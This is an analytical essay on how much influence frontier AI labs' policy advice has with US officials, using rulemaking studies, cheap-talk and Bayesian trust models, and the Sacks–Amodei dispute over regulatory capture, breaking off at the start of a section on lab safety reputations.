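# How much weight a frontier AI lab's policy advice carries with the US government, and what its reputation for safety adds

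## How a lab's advice reaches officials, and how its effect can be measured

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are relevant too because they build their own models and supply computing power to other labs. These companies advise the federal government on what the rules for AI should be. Some of the advice concerns safety, such as how to test a model for dangerous uses, but much of it concerns ordinary business, such as permits for data centres or conflicting state laws.

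Officials follow some of this advice and not the rest, and it is not obvious why. One possible reason is a lab's safety reputation, meaning what a given audience believes about the lab's willingness to make sacrifices to reduce the risks of its models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has staked more on such a reputation than its rivals have. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this gives it more influence in Washington, because officials might have adopted a policy the company asked for anyway, and even a large effect can leave no trace.

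### The routes

A federal agency can publish a request for information (RFI), a public call for comment that need not lead to a binding rule. The National Science Foundation opened one in February 2025 for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir all responded, according to *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student research paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University. In the more formal notice-and-comment procedure, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it makes the rule final.

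A lab can give draft bill text to the staff of a member of Congress or send an executive to testify at a hearing. It can also ask for private meetings with officials in Congress or the executive branch, and officials can appoint its employees to advisory bodies. These routes differ in what they oblige officials to do and in how much outsiders can later learn about what happened.

| Route | Who receives the advice | Must officials answer it? | What outsiders can usually see |
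|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an RFI | An agency or White House office | No | The answer itself |
| Notice and comment | The agency writing the rule | Yes, if the comment is significant | The comments, both versions of the rule, the agency's reasons |
| Draft bill text | Members of Congress and their staff | No | The bill, seldom who drafted which line |
| Testimony | A congressional committee | No | The transcript |
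| Private meeting | Any official | No | At most that it took place, and who came |
| Advisory seat | An agency or the president | No general duty | The membership and any published report |

### When officials have to answer

The text of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, requires agencies only to consider comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts interpreted the Act to require agencies to answer them too. For decades judges treated an unanswered comment as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly. In 2015, in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association, the Supreme Court described a procedural duty, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Courts commonly call a comment significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require changing the rule. An agency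 may pass over a comment that is obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document.

An agency that neglects its duty to respond to comments can lose its rule. Levin's example is Ohio v. EPA (2024), about a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut pollution that drifts from one state to another. The EPA had proposed the plan for 23 states, but after legal disputes it would have applied to only 12. Industry commenters had objected that the plan would not be cost-effective with fewer states in it. The Supreme Court halted the plan because the agency had given no reasoned response to that objection. The four dissenting justices thought only one comment in a huge file had raised the point, and only ambiguously. A single well-aimed comment can therefore matter a good deal in rulemaking, although the law requires the agency only to answer the comment, not to accept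 it.

The duty to consider comments applies to rulemaking, so it does not cover an RFI for a presidential plan, which states what the administration means to do. Officials can ignore every submission, and commenters cannot go to court over it. If an agency uses an RFI to gather facts before it writes a rule, the duty begins only once it has proposed the rule. Even then, the agency can skip the comment period if it finds good cause, for instance that a delay would be contrary to the public interest.

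A legal duty to consider a comment does not show that the comment changed anyone's mind. Dinesh compared the labs' RFI answers with the finished AI Action Plan, found many similarities, and wrote that these "should not be attributed to coincidence", reasoning that the APA requires agencies to consider all relevant comments. The APA did not require that here.

### A ladder of uptake

Uptake is the appearance of a company's recommendation in what government does, whether or not the company caused it. It comes in degrees, and these run roughly from what officials can give away cheaply to what is hardest to trace:

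1. a meeting, in which officials hear the lab out;
2. a citation of the lab's submission in an official document;
3. a change of text that matches what the lab asked for;
4. a rule carried out, with the staff, money or enforcement that it needs;
5. a measure blocked, because the lab did not want it.

Most meetings leave little to study, but some figures exist for those at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget. OIRA reviews important rules before agencies publish them, and outside groups can ask to meet the reviewers. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of this lobbying, published its own count in a post titled *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. It found that regulated industry supplied 65% of the participants and public interest groups 12%, and that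 rules discussed in a meeting were 29% more likely to change than rules that were not.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations that went through the same review. They also found that lobbying was associated with changes to rules, and that change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This could be because companies ask for meetings about contested rules, which might well change anyway. Haeder and Yackee used a selection model, a statistical method for samples that are not random, and concluded only that interest groups can at times use the review to influence a rule.

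A citation shows that an official read a submission, but it doesn't reliably show that the submission changed the policy. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) tracked changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to that text, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that acknowledging a comment lets an agency build a record it can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

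If that is right, a count of citations partly measures how much an agency fears being sued by the commenter. An agency doesn't face that risk when it writes a report after an RFI, so a citation there might be slightly better evidence of influence, though it might also be a courtesy.

A change in a rule's text is harder to fake than a citation. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026, and used language models to link claims in the comments to individual provisions of the rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. When an agency modified a provision, it took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments matched to that provision and engaged with the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For provisions that were new in the final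 rule, the figures were 26% and 32%. When an agency said it agreed with a comment, the comment's wording reached the rule 74% of the time. Stated agreement is therefore a far better sign of influence on a rule than a citation alone.

These rates cover only provisions that agencies changed or added. Agencies modified 12,466 of the proposed provisions they kept and left the other 80,246 unchanged, so a comment objecting to one of those 80,246 does not lower the rates. A language model assigned the labels, and human checkers confirmed its judgement of direct uptake in 80% of 70 test cases.

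Any score of a lab's submission should also give different weights to changes in wording, such as a tidier definition, and changes in substance, such as a new testing requirement. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, looked at rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, report a similar pattern in 116 heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had revised. Organisations, rather than individuals, made up most of the commenters on 87% of the obligations that received only editorial changes, and on 57% of those whose substance changed. Fan and Yao had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organisations, so the exact gap is uncertain.

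A lab can also get its wording into a proposed rule and still not change policy. Spangher and colleagues found that only 57% of the proposed provisions in their data survived into the final rule, and those that survive must still be enforced. A plan without legal force depends even more on what agencies do afterward, since an agency that lacks the money or the interest may let an item lapse.

The effect of advice is hardest to see when it stops a rule. Yackee (2012), in *Ex Parte*, argues that interest groups often have important influence before an agency has proposed anything, while officials are still gathering information and writing a draft. Groups use this stage to put items on the agenda (agenda building) and to keep items off it (agenda blocking). If a company persuades an agency to drop a rule after proposing it, researchers can compare the published draft with the outcome. Spangher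 and colleagues counted 70,279 proposed provisions that agencies deleted. If the company succeeds before the proposal, there may be no public document at all. A tally of public submissions will miss such cases, which may be among the most valuable things a company gets from its access.

### From uptake to weight

To speak of influence one needs a different quantity. A recommendation's weight is the difference it makes to the chance that government adopts a measure:

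weight = P(adopted if the lab asks) − P(adopted if the lab does not ask)

A lab's weight on a policy is how much its request raises the probability that officials adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's request raises the chance of faster permits for data centres from 90% to 95%, and the chance of mandatory testing for new models from 2% to 20%. The lab's weight is 0.05 on permits and 0.18 on testing, even though officials will almost certainly speed up permits and probably won't require testing. Measuring weight only by whether officials do what the lab asks would rank the two requests in the wrong order.

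The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened if the lab had kept quiet. Suppose a lab sends the White House ten requests, seven appear in the plan that follows, and its policy team reports a 70% success rate. But six of the seven were already in the government's programme before the lab wrote. Those six would be expected in the plan even if the lab had sent nothing, so they can't show influence. The lab can therefore claim credit for at most one request in ten, and even that one may have been adopted because another company asked for it or an official thought of it independently.

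A lab can also raise its uptake score without its advice carrying any more weight, by asking for policies that officials have already promised in speeches.

The same scorecard can also understate influence. The three refused requests do not prove that the lab had no influence, since it may have turned a hopeless idea into one with a fair chance. If the lab's staff talked to officials who were drafting the programme, some of the six items in it could have been the lab's own ideas. Yackee's point about early lobbying applies here. Levin quotes two other legal scholars, Hickman and Thomson, who similarly say that the further an agency has gone with a rule, the less likely it is to change it in response to comments. The date to check is therefore that of the lab's first contact with officials, which may be months before its formal submission.

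One lab's weight is also hard to measure because labs often ask for the same things. If Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all want federal law to override state AI laws, any one of them could stop asking without changing the outcome. Each would then have a weight near zero, although the four together might have a great deal. Measuring one lab's weight always means assuming that the others act as before.

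Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. According to Tran and colleagues, Daniel Carpenter argued in 2013 that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The industry and the public may want the same thing, or officials may have reached the same view for their own reasons. So a list of matches between a lab's submission and a government plan supports neither a critic's claim of capture nor the lab's claim of standing in Washington.

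### What studies of comments have found

Researchers have spent about three decades trying to overcome this problem in rulemaking, where the written record is best. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) came to the opposite conclusion in *A Bias Towards Business?*, which analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, and that the effect grew with the share of comments that came from business. They concluded that notice and comment had not "democratized" rulemaking as much as some scholars had suggested.

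Fan and Yao come closer to measuring the missing second probability, because they also looked at parts of rules that few or no commenters had addressed. They split 29 EPA rules into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report, and checked which of them changed between the proposal and the final rule. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Agencies evidently make many changes for reasons unrelated to the comments, so a commenter who takes credit for every change in a rule will usually be claiming too much.

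Even the gap of 17.5 points may not come from the comments, because controversial rules attract both comments and revisions. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes 1, the value for no association. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations that drew at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that drew at least one supporter.

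Spangher and colleagues interpret their own data more optimistically and describe agencies as broadly responsive. Both readings could be right, because agencies borrow from comments when they rewrite a provision, but comments may account for a small part of all the rewriting. Tran and colleagues reviewed this literature and say that the large computational studies find at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

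A more basic limit of this research is that its comparisons don't distinguish between frontier labs. Yackee and Yackee compare business with everyone else, and Fan and Yao compare organisations with individuals, but OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are all businesses and organisations. A general advantage for business would help all three, so it cannot explain why officials might listen to one lab more than another. Any effect of a reputation for safety would have to appear as a difference between labs.

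There is not yet a body of AI rules to repeat the exercise on, either. Tran and colleagues assembled 40 federal dockets on AI, made up of proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies, with 2,664 substantive comments. They could not test the comments' influence because many of the proposals and requests had not led to any regulation. Evidence about the labs therefore has to come from single cases. The useful cases show when the lab made its request, what officials had already written down by then and, most importantly, what happened when the lab asked for something officials had not planned to do.

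## Why a reputation for safety could make advice more believable

A lab knows more about its models than officials do, but it also has a stake in what officials decide. When a lab tells an official that a safety test is necessary or a waste of time, the official has to judge the lab as well as its advice. The simplest reason a safety reputation might matter is that it affects how the official judges the lab.

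### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver cannot check it. The standard model is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed sender reports to a receiver with different preferences, who then makes a decision that affects both of them. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls into. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

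Suppose, for example, that a model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the lab wants one that is laxer by 0.1. If the official took the lab's figure at face value, the lab would report a figure 0.1 too low. The official would expect this and add 0.1 back, so the lab would lower its figure further, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

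A vaguer report can still be believable. Suppose the lab says only "low" (below 0.7) or "high" (above 0.7), and the official sets the strictness at the middle of the range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. If the model's danger is 0.7, the lab wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both. If the danger is greater, the lab prefers the stricter rule, and if it is smaller, the laxer one, so the lab has no reason to lie. With a gap of 0.01 between what the two sides want, the lab could credibly distinguish as many as seven ranges. With a gap of 0.25 or more, it could distinguish none, and the official would do best to ignore the report.

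The lab loses from this too. Crawford and Sobel found that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides expect to do best when the report is as detailed as their differing interests allow.

In this example the official knows how large the gap is, but real officials have to guess. An official who believes in a lab's safety reputation is guessing that the gap is small, at least on safety questions. The same official might reasonably guess that it is larger when the lab asks for cheaper electricity.

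Some of what a lab tells officials is not cheap talk. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extended the model to senders who can also use a channel in which misreporting is costly. Officials also don't have to take a lab's test result on trust if government scientists can reproduce it. Recommendations are harder to check, because nobody can observe in advance whether a rule will do more good than harm.

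### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an official thinks a proposed measure has a 0.5 probability of being good, and a lab then recommends it. The official does not know whether the lab is sincere or self-interested. A sincere lab sometimes makes mistakes, so it recommends a good measure with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. A self-interested lab that would profit from the measure recommends it with probability 0.9 whether it is good or bad.

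Let the official's trust be the probability that the lab is sincere, and start with trust of 0.8. If the measure is good, the chance of hearing a recommendation is 0.9, whichever kind of lab it is. If the measure is bad, the chance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. Because the official began at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | recommended) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.34) ≈ 0.73.

If the official's trust in the lab is only 0.2, the chance that the lab would recommend a bad measure rises to 0.76. After hearing the recommendation, the official puts the probability that the measure is good at about 0.54, so the advice has barely changed the official's view.

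Now suppose the measure would cost the lab money, so that a self-interested lab recommends it with probability 0.1 whether it is good or bad. With trust of 0.2, the probability of a recommendation is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if the measure is good and 0.12 if it is bad, so a recommendation raises the official's belief that the measure is good to about 0.68. Advice against the adviser's interest is persuasive because a self-interested adviser would seldom give it, so the official can infer that the lab is probably sincere.

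| Official's trust in the lab | Belief if the measure profits the lab | Belief if the measure costs the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Raising trust from 0.2 to 0.8 adds nearly 0.2 to the official's belief when the measure would benefit the lab, but only about 0.12 when it would hurt the lab. A safety reputation therefore helps a lab most when it asks for something in its own interest. Officials take a request seriously even from a lab they distrust when the measure would plainly hurt that lab.

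A request's weight, meaning the difference it makes to the chance of adoption, depends on these beliefs and on how sure the official must be before acting. If the official acts only when the chance that the measure is good is above 0.7, a profitable request succeeds for the lab with trust of 0.8 and fails for the lab with trust of 0.2. But trust helps most with officials who are undecided. If the official had started out thinking the measure had only a 0.1 chance of being good, the trusted lab's recommendation would have raised that to just 0.23.

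A careful reasoner would respond to advice this way, but officials may not. They may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as wanting a company's support.

### How labs earn trust, and how guarding it distorts their advice

By the same arithmetic, a lab that recommends a measure that profits it gains no credibility if the measure turns out well, but loses credibility if it turns out badly. Suppose the lab starts with trust of 0.8 and the official later learns how the measure turned out. If it was good, trust stays at 0.8, because both kinds of lab would have recommended it with the same probability. If it was bad, trust falls to 0.47.

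A lab gains more trust by passing up an advantage. If trust in a lab starts at 0.2, it rises to 0.67 when the lab declines to recommend a profitable measure that later proves bad. It rises to 0.58 when the lab asks for a measure that would cost it money, even before anyone knows whether the measure is good.

Such a request resembles a costly signal, an act that only a sender with the claimed quality would find worthwhile. But a lab takes a risk by asking for an expensive rule only if officials might adopt it, so officials should discount a lab's endorsement of a bill it expects to fail. They should also look at what the lab does once a bill has a real chance of passing. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

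A lab that wants to keep its reputation may also give worse advice. Suppose a sincere lab, which an official trusts at 0.8, knows that a measure is good but would also profit from it. Recommending the measure would lower the official's trust to 0.71 for the time being, while staying silent would raise it to 0.95. A lab that expects to need its credibility for something more important next year might well stay silent, and the official would miss good advice. Once officials expect this, they also learn less from the recommendations they do receive. If sincere labs recommended good but profitable measures only half the time, a recommendation would raise the official's belief that the measure is good to 0.63 instead of 0.73.

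Conversely, a lab that cares about its image may back rules that are expensive for it but achieve little, because asking for them still makes it look sincere. A self-interested lab could do this deliberately, accepting a modest cost now so that officials believe it later when it asks for something lucrative. For both reasons, officials should give a lab's sacrifices somewhat less weight than the table implies.

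### Who profits from safety rules

So far the official has known whether the measure would profit the lab. With safety rules, this is often exactly what people disagree about.

The classic reason to be suspicious of an industry's advice on its own regulation comes from the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly to their advantage. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites this conclusion to argue for governing new technology with existing general law, such as contract law and liability for harm. Dickinson reasons that the benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few large companies while its costs are spread over many people, so the companies have more reason to get involved.

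When regulation benefits a large company, the usual reason is a fixed cost. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a safety rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $7 billion in revenue would pay 0.07% of it, and a start-up with $10 million would pay half. The large company might gladly pay if the rule removed a competitor. Its request for regulation would then look like a sacrifice but be profitable, and the official should use the other column of the table.

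The structure of the AI industry gives some reason to suspect that a leading lab wants regulation to keep out competitors, and some reason to doubt it. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out that the most capable models cost a great deal to train but very little to run for each additional user. This favours a natural monopoly, a market that a single firm can supply most cheaply, and they warn that concentration may lead to more regulatory capture. But if training costs already keep most firms away from the frontier, a leading lab has less need for regulation that does the same. It would gain more from rules that burden cheaper models behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition.

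Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about capture in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for developers of general-purpose models. They count industry influence as capture only if it produces policy that is against the public interest. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time.

The experts mostly worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that companies were doing so. One said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that AI developers were not trying to build such barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products. That second reason no longer holds. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026)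 cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion.

A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. This motive fits a safety-minded lab better than Stigler's does. The company could be right that its practices are good, but officials would still learn little from its support for the rule, because the rule would cost it almost nothing.

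*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) raises a different objection, that safety work can lead to less regulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commit the labs to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability. According to Yew and Judge, companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support binding rules, two claims that both favour leaving the companies in charge.

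Their examples come from several labs. Discussing SB 1047, a proposed California safety law, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that the early state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI told the government in 2023 that the science of assessing AI risks was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from its AI Act. Such an exemption could place Meta's Llama models under lighter rules, because Meta calls them open-source, although others dispute the label.

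Yew and Judge's argument is about how the safety measures affect regulation. They don't claim that the measures fail or that the companies are insincere, and a young science may indeed be a poor basis for detailed law. Their argument fits the finding that trust matters most when the adviser stands to gain from the advice. Officials will expect a lab with no safety reputation to call a bill too strict, but if Anthropic does so, they may conclude that the bill does go too far. Anthropic's reputation would then help to weaken a rule, even though the lab earned that reputation by supporting strict ones.

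### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

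404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connects the complaint to two positions Anthropic had taken. The company had opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, and it had backed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols.

Amodei answered a week later, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard and had supported the California bill because Congress was moving too slowly. The bill exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups. He argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He added that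 Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese state control, which he said no other frontier lab had done.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei responded on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. In the exchange that followed, Sacks wrote that an AI regulator, a "DMV for AI", would create long queues of models waiting for approval. (The DMV is the state office that issues driving licences, proverbial for its waiting times.)

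### What the advice costs the lab

Sacks and Amodei in effect disagree about which column of the worked example's table applies. An official with trust of 0.2 should barely react if Anthropic profits from the rules it asks for, but should move to 0.68 if the rules cost Anthropic money. Much of the public quarrel was about whether Anthropic's leaders truly fear AI, but that matters less to such an official than what the rules would cost the company.

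The $500 million revenue threshold is evidence in Amodei's favor, because a lab that wanted regulation to keep start-ups out would be unlikely to propose exempting them. Under the hypothetical rule costing $5 million a year, the smallest company covered would pay 1% of its revenue, and the start-up that would have lost half its revenue would pay nothing. The exemption therefore removes the case where Stigler's theory is strongest, which is also the one Sacks had complained about. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an exemption also makes a bill easier to pass, and 1% is still 14 times the share that a company with $7 billion in revenue would pay.

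Amodei's point about customers is weaker. The start-ups that buy access to Anthropic's models mostly build products on them, and a company can value those customers while wishing that nobody else would train a competing model. The point also appeals to Anthropic's self-interest, so it isn't evidence that the company is making a sacrifice.

The exemption also doesn't settle whether the law favours some of the largest companies over others. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed it too if it helped big incumbents in general. The law would also have given Anthropic little advantage of the kind the former staffer described over OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because all three already published safety frameworks.

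So the publication requirement probably wasn't much of a barrier to competitors or much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. If a self-interested lab would support such a rule about half the time, regardless of its merits, an official with trust of 0.2 should raise their confidence in the rule from 0.5 to about 0.57. That is much closer to what Sacks's account implies than to what Amodei's does, although it doesn't require Anthropic to have been scheming.

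Compulsory approval before release would be different, because a frontier lab would lose sales each week it waited. Sacks's two complaints conflict here. If a regulator would hold back American AI companies, it would hold back Anthropic too, and Anthropic's request for one would look more like advice against its own interest. He could answer that delays hurt trailing companies more than the leader, or that a rich company could survive a delay that would ruin a smaller one. The exemptions Amodei favours for smaller companies would partly answer the second point.

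Revenue that a lab has given up is better evidence than its support for a rule, since the lab bears the loss whatever officials decide. Amodei's example of Chinese-controlled companies fits this description, though he gave no figure, and it is more relevant to national security than to start-ups. Caution can also bring in revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large corporate customers. Some of the apparent cost of caution may therefore be closer to marketing, and officials would have to subtract the extra sales before treating it as a sacrifice.

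Critics can make a lab's advice less believable without proving their case. Suppose the official whose trust in the lab is 0.2 thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a supposedly costly rule would secretly profit the lab. The lab's recommendation then raises the official's belief to 0.60 instead of 0.68, which removes more than half of the difference between the two columns. If the official's trust is 0.8, the lab loses much less, because even certainty that it would profit lowers the result only from 0.80 to 0.73.

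Distrust also affects how officials interpret a lab's request for regulation. Suppose two officials each think there is a 50% chance that a rule would profit the lab, and then hear the lab ask for it. The official with trust of 0.8 raises that estimate to 57%. The official with trust of 0.2 raises it to 81%, reasoning that a company like this one wouldn't ask unless it stood to gain. Each further request can therefore look public-spirited to one official and self-serving to another, even though both are reasoning correctly from their initial levels of trust.

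Accusations of regulatory capture deserve the same scrutiny as the labs' advice. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, particularly when they serve the accusing company's own interests. Venture capitalists who invest in AI start-ups stand to gain from lighter rules, so their warnings about capture also come from an interested party. Officials can learn more by estimating the extra staff, delays and lost sales a given rule would mean for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a smaller rival, which they can do without deciding whom to trust.

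## How a safety reputation is won and lost, and whether reputation opens doors

In theory, officials should give more weight to advice from a company they trust. Researchers have studied whether officials actually treat well-regarded companies better, but mostly in other industries. These studies have usually measured access, such as invitations to testify or government contracts, because access is better documented than influence.

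### Good reputations and congressional hearings

In *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, Werner (2015) followed the large American companies in the S&P 500 for 11 years and compared their appearances before Congress with their reputations for social responsibility. Companies with stronger reputations got more access. The advantage varied with how politically active a company already was and with the policymakers' party. Werner attributes the advantage to policymakers using reputation as a shortcut for telling companies apart.

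Companies and their shareholders value testifying before Congress. University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds* describes research showing that investors responded favourably when Fortune 500 firms testified between 2004 and 2014. But testimony can also go badly for a company, particularly if the committee calls it to explain a scandal, so the number of appearances is an imperfect measure of favour.

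Werner's data included the companies' finances and political activity, which makes it less likely that wealth or political engagement explains the whole pattern. But companies with good reputations may differ in other ways, such as having executives who are better witnesses.

### What happens after a boycott

Sudden damage to a company's reputation gives a cleaner test, because researchers can compare the same company before and after. McDonnell and Werner (2016) studied consumer boycotts in *Blacklisted Businesses* and found that after a boycott, politicians returned more of the company's campaign contributions, Congress invited it to fewer hearings, and the government awarded it fewer contracts.

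An earlier version, McDonnell and Werner's *Blacklisted Benefactors* (2015), covers only the contributions but describes the method in detail. The researchers searched six large American newspapers from 1990 to 2007 for reports of boycotts and found 203 cases with full financial data. They matched each boycotted company with a similar, unboycotted one in the same industry. They measured the change in the share of refunded contributions from the quarter before the boycott to the quarter after it, then subtracted the change at the matched companies. This difference-in-differences method removes changes that would have happened anyway, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their trends were roughly parallel before the boycotts.

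The refunded share rose by 1.6 percentage points more at the boycotted companies, which roughly doubled it. The loss of contracts was larger in dollars. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that a boycotted company lost roughly $167 million in contracts in one quarter.

McDonnell and Werner attribute the refunds to what they call associative risk, a politician's fear that a company's bad name will rub off. When the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Goldman Sachs for deceiving investors, for example, journalists listed the politicians who had taken the bank's money, and opponents pressed them to give it back. If this explanation is right, refunds should rise most when voters are likely to notice the connection. The results fit:

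| Boycotts or companies with a clear effect | Rise in refunded share, in percentage points | Comparison group with no clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in more than one newspaper article | 3.4 | Covered only once |
| Company absent from *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies | 2.9 | Company on the list |
| Issue among those that voters called the country's most important problem | 2.1 | Other issues |
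| Company in an unregulated industry | 1.8 | Regulated industry |

These comparisons are less certain than the overall result. McDonnell and Werner tested whether each group differed from companies without a boycott, but not whether the two groups in each row differed from each other. When both groups are small, a clear effect in one and an unclear effect in the other can arise by chance.

Companies that publicised good works in the six months after the boycott saw no clear rise in refunds, while those that did not saw a rise of 2.1 points. Companies that gave in to the boycotters' demands seem to have gained nothing, and may even have done worse than those that refused. McDonnell and Werner suspect that giving in confirms the accusation. But the companies chose how to respond, so those that gave in may have been in more trouble from the start.

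McDonnell told the magazine that the effect on contributions came mainly from Democrats. She thought Republicans had less to fear because voters already associate them with business.

### Access is not adoption

These outcomes are separate from policy decisions. Lawmakers can hear a company's testimony and ignore its proposal, and a senator can return a company's cheque and still vote the way the company wanted.

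Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a good reputation raises a company's chance of being invited to a hearing from 20% to 40%, and that testifying raises the chance that Congress adopts the company's proposal by five percentage points. The reputation doubles the chance of an invitation, but the added access makes adoption only one percentage point more likely (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01). A trusted witness might also be more persuasive at the hearing, but that effect would not show up in data on invitations.

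Counting visible access can also overstate what a company loses, because a politician who avoids the company in public may still deal with it in private. Werner said in an interview with Brooks in *Q&A* that boycotted companies turned to lobbying, which they had to disclose only in general terms. Their chief executives also gave more to campaigns in their own names, and members of the executives' families appeared to do the same.

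Hiatt and Park (2013), which McDonnell and Werner cite in their earlier version, comes closest to a study of government decisions. They examined companies' petitions for approval of genetically modified plants and found that regulators were less likely to approve a product after public protests against it. Protests also made regulators rely more on outside signs of legitimacy, such as support from powerful companies in the industry. So a bad public image can affect what government decides, at least when a company needs permission for a specific product. A lab recommending a general rule is in a different position, because officials who agree with the rule can adopt it without doing the lab a favour.

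There are other reasons not to apply these results directly to frontier labs. The boycotts were over issues such as child labour in Nike's supply chain and a company's ban on guns in its car park, and an official can't judge a company's technical advice from disputes like these. Frontier labs also get access more easily than typical large companies do. Any lab could respond to the request for information on the AI Action Plan, whatever officials thought of the lab. Finally, the boycott studies measure what a company loses when its reputation suffers, which may be more than it gains from an excellent reputation.

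### What the labs' reputations rest on

Outsiders judge how safe a lab is mainly from its promises, the documents it publishes and the ratings others give it.

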